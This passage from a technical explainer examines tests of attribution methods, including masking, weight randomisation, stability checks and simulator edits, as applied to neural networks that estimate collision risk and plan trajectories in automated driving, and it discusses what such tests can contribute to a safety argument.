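Changing an input and running the network again shows how that change affects the output in one scene. Researchers can also make such changes across many scenes to test whether the inputs an attribution method ranks highly are the ones that affect the output. Other tests change the network's weights, the attribution method or the traffic itself. An attribution can pass any of these tests for the wrong reason, or fail for a reason unrelated to its quality.

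### Masking the top-ranked inputs

The most common test replaces the inputs with the highest shares and records how far the output falls. Researchers usually replace inputs one at a time, in descending order of share, and plot the output against the fraction replaced. A steep early drop counts in favour of the attribution. A reverse version starts with the lowest-ranked inputs, and the output should stay near its original value for as long as possible. Haug and colleagues used the first version to compare baselines.

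Sundararajan and colleagues doubted this test. A picture with missing pixels may resemble nothing in the training data, and the score can drop for that reason alone. A bad result could therefore come from the altered data, the model or the attribution method, and we can't tell which from the test.

In a traffic scene, the replacement value can make a correct attribution fail the test. In the earlier example, a car at distance d adds max(0, 1 − 2d) to the risk, and d = 0.25. With the edge of the sensing range as the baseline, the car correctly gets a share of +0.5. If the test then masks the car by setting d to 0, which means contact with the ego car, the estimate rises from 0.5 to 1 instead of falling, so the attribution fails.

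The opposite error, in which a masking test confirms misleading shares, is harder to notice. When the cars' risks add up, each car's share is exactly the change in the estimate when that car returns to its baseline value. The shares therefore always pass a masking test that uses the same baseline, whatever that baseline is. With contact as the baseline, the test would confirm even the shares that ranked the harmless car above the dangerous one by magnitude.

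Redundancy also distorts the result. If either of two close cars is enough to make the estimate high, masking the top-ranked one hardly lowers it, so the attribution appears to fail even though the ranking is right. Masking both cars and looking at the whole curve makes the redundancy easier to spot.

### Randomising the weights

A method that explains what a network has learned should give different results when the network's trained weights are replaced with random ones. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by randomizing the weights of trained image networks, layer by layer from the output backwards, and comparing the saliency maps before and after. The plain gradient's maps changed, but those from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, hardly did. Guided backpropagation's maps mostly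 trace the edges in the image, so they can look convincing without showing anything about what the network learned.

Integrated gradients depends on the weights, but part of its result comes from the input alone, because it multiplies each average slope by the entry's difference from the baseline. A linear network whose slopes are independent draws from a normal distribution centred on 0 can stand in for a random network. Suppose one car is straight ahead at 80% of the sensing radius and another is straight behind at 20%, both at the ego car's speed and heading. If the zero baseline means contact, the cars differ from it only in forward position and distance, each by 0.8 for the far car and 0.2 for the near one. The far car's score is then larger in magnitude in 84% of these networks.

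If a trained network ranks far cars above near ones, the ranking may therefore reflect only this tendency. In SafeDQN's pictures, close cars often ranked highest, which is mildly reassuring because it runs against the tendency. Schmidt and colleagues did not report a comparison with random networks, which would take little compute for two layers of 256 units. An analyst could compute the per-car scores for a hundred random networks and see how often a close, crossing car ranks first by chance.

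Passing this test is a minimum requirement. It shows that the scores depend on the weights, but they could still describe the weights badly.

### Comparing methods with each other

Two attribution methods are often not independent, so agreement between them does not necessarily confirm either one. For a ReLU network without biases, integrated gradients with a zero baseline returns the same shares as gradient times input, so their agreement adds no evidence. Two methods that use the same bad baseline can also agree on a misleading ranking.

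The two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they can answer different questions, as they did for the two close cars. Comparing them is most useful when we have reason to expect agreement, for example when the cars' risks are thought to add up. A gap then means that the cars interact or that the integral was approximated with too few steps.

### When a small change moves the estimate

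A stability test measures how much the output or the attribution changes when the input changes slightly. SafeDQN would be a natural subject for such a test, because Schmidt and colleagues noticed while inspecting their pictures that both the risk and the utility estimator were "relatively sensitive to small variations in the observation". They considered this sensible where a small difference in position leads to a very different trajectory, but also a possible source of wrong decisions, and they left remedies to future work. They do not report how small the variations were or how much the estimates changed.

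Near a conflict point, where the paths of two cars cross, a jump in the risk estimate can be correct. Suppose the ego car will occupy the crossing from 1.0 to 2.0 seconds from now, and neither car can change its timing any more. Car A will just miss the ego car if it arrives in 2.1 seconds, but will collide with it if it arrives in 1.9 seconds. At 10 metres per second, A's current position differs by only 2 metres between the two cases, which is 0.04 in a scaled position entry if the sensing radius is 50 metres. An accurate estimate has to go from nearly 0 to nearly 1 over that distance.

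When A is 40 metres ahead on an open road and driving at the ego car's speed, moving it by 2 metres should barely change the risk estimate. If the estimate jumps from 0.05 to 0.30, the cause is in the network.

To tell the two cases apart, an analyst can apply the earlier check against simulated drives to both versions of the scene, with the same random settings for each. The table shows invented results for three pairs of scenes:

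| Estimates for the two scenes | Average simulated cost | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 0.90 | 0.04 and 0.88 | The danger itself jumps |
| 0.05 and 0.30 | 0.04 and 0.05 | The network is unstable here |
| 0.05 and 0.06 | 0.04 and 0.88 | The network misses a danger |

The last row is the worst of the three, and a test that rewards stability alone would give it the best mark.

A hundred drives from each scene are enough to separate a cost of 0.1 from one of 0.5, but confirming a difference of 0.02 between two scenes with a cost of about 0.05 takes nearly a thousand. The method can also miss errors in Q_C, because the simulated car follows the network's own estimates. If an error makes the car brake in one scene and accelerate in the other, the simulated cost can jump along with the estimate. The analyst should therefore check whether the car acted differently in the two scenes and, if so,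 repeat the drives with the same actions in both.

The attribution can jump even when the estimate does not. Suppose the estimate is the larger of two cars' values, with A at 0.50 and B at 0.49. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zeros gives the whole 0.50 to A. If the two values swap, B gets all of it, although the estimate is still 0.50 and the network is working normally. The Shapley values change by only 0.01, with A's falling from 0.255 to 0.245 and B's rising from 0.245 to 0.255. Unstable attributions to the cars may therefore come from the traffic itself, the network or the attribution method. Rerunning the simulator shows only whether the traffic is the cause.

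### The same risk with different attributions

Attributions can also differ for good reason between two moments with the same level of risk. In *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) showed short video clips of 105 scripted motorway events, such as a car merging and then braking hard, to 2,164 people, who rated the danger at the most dangerous moment of each clip from 0 to 10. The researchers used the 141,628 ratings to infer a continuous curve of perceived risk for each event, then trained a network to predict the curve from 36 measurements of the vehicles' motion. On events held out from training, the network's typical error was about half a point, and its predictions correlated with the curve within each event at 0.81 on average.

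They explained this network with SHAP, not with integrated gradients. They grouped the inputs into conflict cues, such as relative speed and the braking needed to avoid a collision, and stability cues, such as spacing and speed. Then they computed each group's share of the total magnitude:

| Level of perceived risk | Conflict cues, risk stable | Conflict cues, risk rising |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 0.425 | 0.582 |
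| High | 0.400 | 0.591 |

Within the same event and at the same risk level, the conflict share was typically 0.128 higher when risk was rising than when it was stable (95% interval 0.083 to 0.240). The share of stability cues was typically 0.101 higher when risk was falling than when it was rising. An alarm triggered by any change in the ranking of inputs at constant risk would therefore go off during ordinary manoeuvres.

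Some of the pattern may come from how He and colleagues constructed the curves. They used response shapes that begin at scripted moments, such as the start of braking, so the curve tends to rise just when accelerations and relative speeds are changing. The target is also the risk that viewers felt, which may differ from the chance of a crash. The researchers say the attributions describe how the predictor uses its inputs and are not direct evidence about what happens in people's brains.

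### Training a network for stable attributions

Someone can also make an attribution misleading on purpose while the prediction stays the same. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, tried to prevent unstable attributions during training instead of detecting them afterwards. For each training image x with its correct label, they minimise

loss(x) + λ × max over x̃ near x of Σ_i |IG_i(x, x̃)|

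The loss measures how wrong the network's prediction is. The second term uses the image x̃ in the neighbourhood of x for which the attribution of the change in loss is largest. The original image is the baseline and the altered image is the input, so the attribution explains how the small alteration changed the loss.

Without the absolute values, the shares would add up to loss(x̃) − loss(x) by completeness. With λ = 1, the whole expression would then become the largest loss in the neighbourhood, which ordinary adversarial training minimises. That training keeps the prediction stable but allows large shares that cancel, which the new term penalises. A second version of the method combines both aims by minimising the largest value of the loss at x̃ plus a multiple of the sum of the shares' absolute values.

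Chen and colleagues tested four sets of images under small alterations designed to disturb the attributions and leave the predictions intact. The table gives the average share of the most important pixels (the top 100, or the top 1,000 for flowers) that stayed among the most important after the alteration:

| Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Attribution term | Both aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
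| Handwritten digits | 46.6% | 62.6% | 71.4% | 72.5% |
| Clothing | 39.0% | 46.1% | 59.2% | 72.1% |
| Traffic signs | 54.2% | 68.9% | 74.8% | 74.0% |
| Flowers | 8.1% | 55.9% | 64.7% | 66.3% |

The gain over ordinary training is large, and much of it comes from adversarial training alone. For the ranking of all pixels, only the version with both aims beat adversarial training on every dataset. That version was also 0.8 to 5.4 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary training. The optimisation did not work as well as intended. On the digits, the loss ended at about 1 while the attribution term was still between 10 and 20. The researchers suspect that the second derivatives the optimisation requires are numerically unstable in deep networks.

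They concede that a stable attribution need not be correct, but add that "a model with brittle attribution can never be trusted". Requiring stability is reasonable for a photograph of a flower, because an invisible change doesn't alter which flower it shows. At the crossing, 2 metres separate a miss from a collision, and a risk network whose output and attributions stayed constant over that distance would be wrong. The training method could cause this error, because it assumes the correct answer is the same throughout the neighbourhood of x.

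Adapting Chen and colleagues' method to risk estimates would require either a neighbourhood no larger than the sensors' measurement error or new simulated costs for each altered scene. With the small neighbourhood, the network would be stable against noise and could still react to real differences in position. Chen and colleagues tested only image classifiers, so it is unknown whether either option works for risk estimates.

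### Testing a story by changing the game

Masking an input usually produces one that could not occur. Changing a simulator's state avoids this problem, and Atrey and colleagues used this method to test people's explanations of how Atari agents behave. In Breakout, the player uses a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, and a tunnel through the wall lets the ball bounce around behind it and score quickly. Saliency maps often highlighted the area around a tunnel, and researchers had taken this as a sign that the agent had learned to aim for one.

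Atrey and colleagues moved the tunnel to other positions along the wall and recomputed the maps. The bright area generally did not move with the tunnel, which suggests that the brightness depended on screen position rather than on the tunnel. The agents and maps date from the late 2010s, so the result is weak evidence about current methods, but the procedure requires only a simulator with an editable state.

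In the SUMO simulator, one can test this at a roundabout by moving the highlighted car to another entry, keeping its time to the conflict point the same, and checking whether the high score follows it. If the score stays with whatever car is at the old entry, the network has learned to associate danger with a place on its training road. The attribution pictures could still look sensible in that case, because cars at that entry often do cross the agent's path.

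### Lane changes and camera images

Evaluations on driving networks have continued to use masking. Shi, Li and colleagues tested a path method on two networks in *Traffic Scene-Informed Attribution of Autonomous Driving Decisions* (its header is dated 2021, but it cites work from 2025). The first network uses traffic data to predict whether a driver will keep the lane, change left or change right. The second uses a camera image to choose between driving on, braking, turning left and turning right.

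The method keeps the path formula of integrated gradients but replaces the baseline and the straight path. For the lane-change network, it searches for a starting point where the predicted manoeuvre has a probability of only 0.3, just below an even split between three choices. The path then moves step by step towards the real input, in the direction that most quickly restores the pattern of gradient times activation in a later layer. In the table, the output should be low after masking from the top of the ranking and high after masking from the bottom. SAMP and IDGI are earlier methods, and IDGI is a variant of integrated gradients.

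| Method | Lane change, top first | Lane change, bottom first | Camera, top first | Camera, bottom first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 0.134 | 0.889 | 0.136 | 0.835 |
| With a zero baseline | 0.166 | 0.821 | 0.158 | 0.771 |
| With a straight path | 0.171 | 0.808 | 0.166 | 0.762 |
| SAMP | 0.152 | 0.831 | 0.125 | 0.794 |
| IDGI | 0.187 | 0.747 | 0.159 | 0.762 |

Each of the two variants undoes one of the changes. No row in the table combines a starting point of zeros with a straight-line path, so the table has no results for plain integrated gradients as SafeDQN uses it. On the lane-change network, zeros mostly did better than random noise as a starting point, possibly because that network's data describe absent vehicles partly with zeros. The comparison has no error margins. It may also favour the new method, because the search for the starting point lowers the same score that these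 tests measure.

In a separate experiment, Shi and colleagues avoided unreal inputs by retraining the lane-change network with one statistic left out. The network receives seven statistics of each measurement, such as its mean and minimum. Over all predictions, the standard deviation accounted for only 1.6% of the attributions and the 75th percentile for 24.3%. Leaving out the standard deviation did not reduce accuracy, but leaving out the 75th percentile reduced it significantly, as the attributions suggested.

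Retraining has its own weakness, because it tests a new network instead of the one the attribution explained. For example, a SafeDQN network retrained without the distance entry could compute the distance from the position and do just as well, even if the original network had relied heavily on the entry.

### Attribution as a warning signal

If attributions describe how a network reaches its plan, their pattern might show when the plan is likely to be bad. *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD, three networks that plan the car's next few seconds from the images of six cameras. The tests used the 150 validation scenes of nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. They were open-loop, meaning that the network only proposed a trajectory and the recorded traffic did not react to it.

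The attributions in this study come from a search over masked images and involve no gradients. The method divides each image into small regions and looks for those where the planned trajectory stays close to the original if only they are kept, and changes a lot if they are removed. The search is greedy and considers groups of neighbouring regions first, then the parts of each group. Each step adds the candidate that most improves a weighted sum of the two criteria, and a region's score is the improvement it brought when added.

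From the magnitudes of these scores, the researchers compute three statistics:

- entropy, which is low when a few places in the six images hold most of the attribution
- spatial variance, which is low when the attribution within each image is bunched together
- the Gini coefficient across cameras, which is 0 if all six have equal attribution and 0.83 if one camera has all of it

They expected plans that lean on little evidence to be riskier, and compared the statistics with two outcomes. The first is trajectory error, the average distance between the planned and the recorded trajectory. The second is whether the planned trajectory overlaps an obstacle at any point. For collisions they report the AUROC, the probability that a random colliding plan gets a higher score than a random collision-free one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Each cell gives BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD in that order:

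| Information used | Rank correlation with trajectory error | AUROC for collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Number and layout of objects | 0.14, 0.03, 0.23 | 0.61, 0.55, 0.64 |
| Three attribution statistics | 0.31, 0.30, 0.31 | 0.77, 0.77, 0.77 |
| Both | 0.37, 0.31, 0.35 | 0.79, 0.77, 0.80 |

The signal carried over to new scenes. When the researchers fitted the statistics on 80% of the scenes and tested them on the rest, the AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.78. The 10% of plans with the highest scores included 40 to 42% of the plans with the largest errors (also the top 10%), about four times as many as random flagging would find.

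The meaning of the statistics is less clear. Entropy was the best single predictor for BridgeAD and UniAD, but its correlation with GenAD's trajectory error was only 0.04. Spatial variance predicted that error best. Yang and colleagues flip signs in their tables so that a larger value always means more risk, so readers can't tell from the tables whether concentrated attributions accompany higher risk. In their discussion, they list "spatially diffuse" reliance among the patterns that do, the opposite of what they expected for variance.

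The attributions might merely reflect the scene, so the researchers added ten more controls, including the ego car's speed and the number of objects nearby. Speed alone had a correlation of 0.40 with UniAD's trajectory error, more than the three attribution statistics together. Adding the attribution statistics to the ten controls still improved the prediction of collisions for all three networks. But the model with only the controls seems poorly fitted, because its AUROC for GenAD was 0.48, worse than guessing, although speed by itself reached 0.65. The researchers also left out anything computed from the planned trajectory, such as its length or the time to collision, because they considered it too close to the outcomes. The study therefore does not show whether attributions add anything to a simple collision check on the plan.

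Replacing the search with RISE, which scores regions by masking many random parts of the image, weakened the signal to AUROCs of 0.64, 0.65 and 0.73. RISE was also less faithful in masking tests. This fits the idea that better attributions give better warnings, but two methods are too few to establish it. Both methods work by masking, so the result does not extend to integrated gradients. The paper suggests gradient-based methods as future work, partly for speed, since the search took 3 to 21 minutes per sample.

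For SafeDQN, the corresponding experiment would compute the entropy of the per-car scores and test whether it predicts errors in Q_C. The camera study provides no evidence about what the result would be.

### What a safety argument can take from a passed test

A safety argument is a structured case that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. A passed test can support a narrow claim in that argument, such as that moving the top-ranked car out of the agent's path lowers the network's estimate more than moving any other car does. The analysts have to fix the replacement values and the pass mark in advance and draw the scenes at random, because scenes chosen for their convincing pictures are weak evidence.

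If the test has no failures in 300 random scenes, the failure rate in such scenes is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below one in a thousand, the threshold that SafeDQN sets for crashes, takes about 3,000 scenes with no failures. The result holds only for the network and kind of road tested, so a retrained network or a new roundabout needs a new test.

No test of the attributions can support the claim that the estimate is accurate. If an accurate risk network's output is divided by 100, every attribution shrinks by the same factor, by linearity, so the ranking of the cars is unchanged. The masking curves keep their shape, the attributions still change when the weights are randomised, and the estimate becomes a hundred times less sensitive to small changes in the scene. The rescaled network would therefore pass every test that the original passed, even though it outputs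 a risk of 0.005 where the true risk is 0.5. Comparing its estimates with simulated drives would reveal the error.

Yang and colleagues similarly warn that their AUROC of 0.77 does not certify a planner as safe, and they recommend independent tests in which the planner drives. In a safety argument, a failed attribution test may be more useful than a passed one, because it identifies a specific scene for developers to rerun in the simulator.
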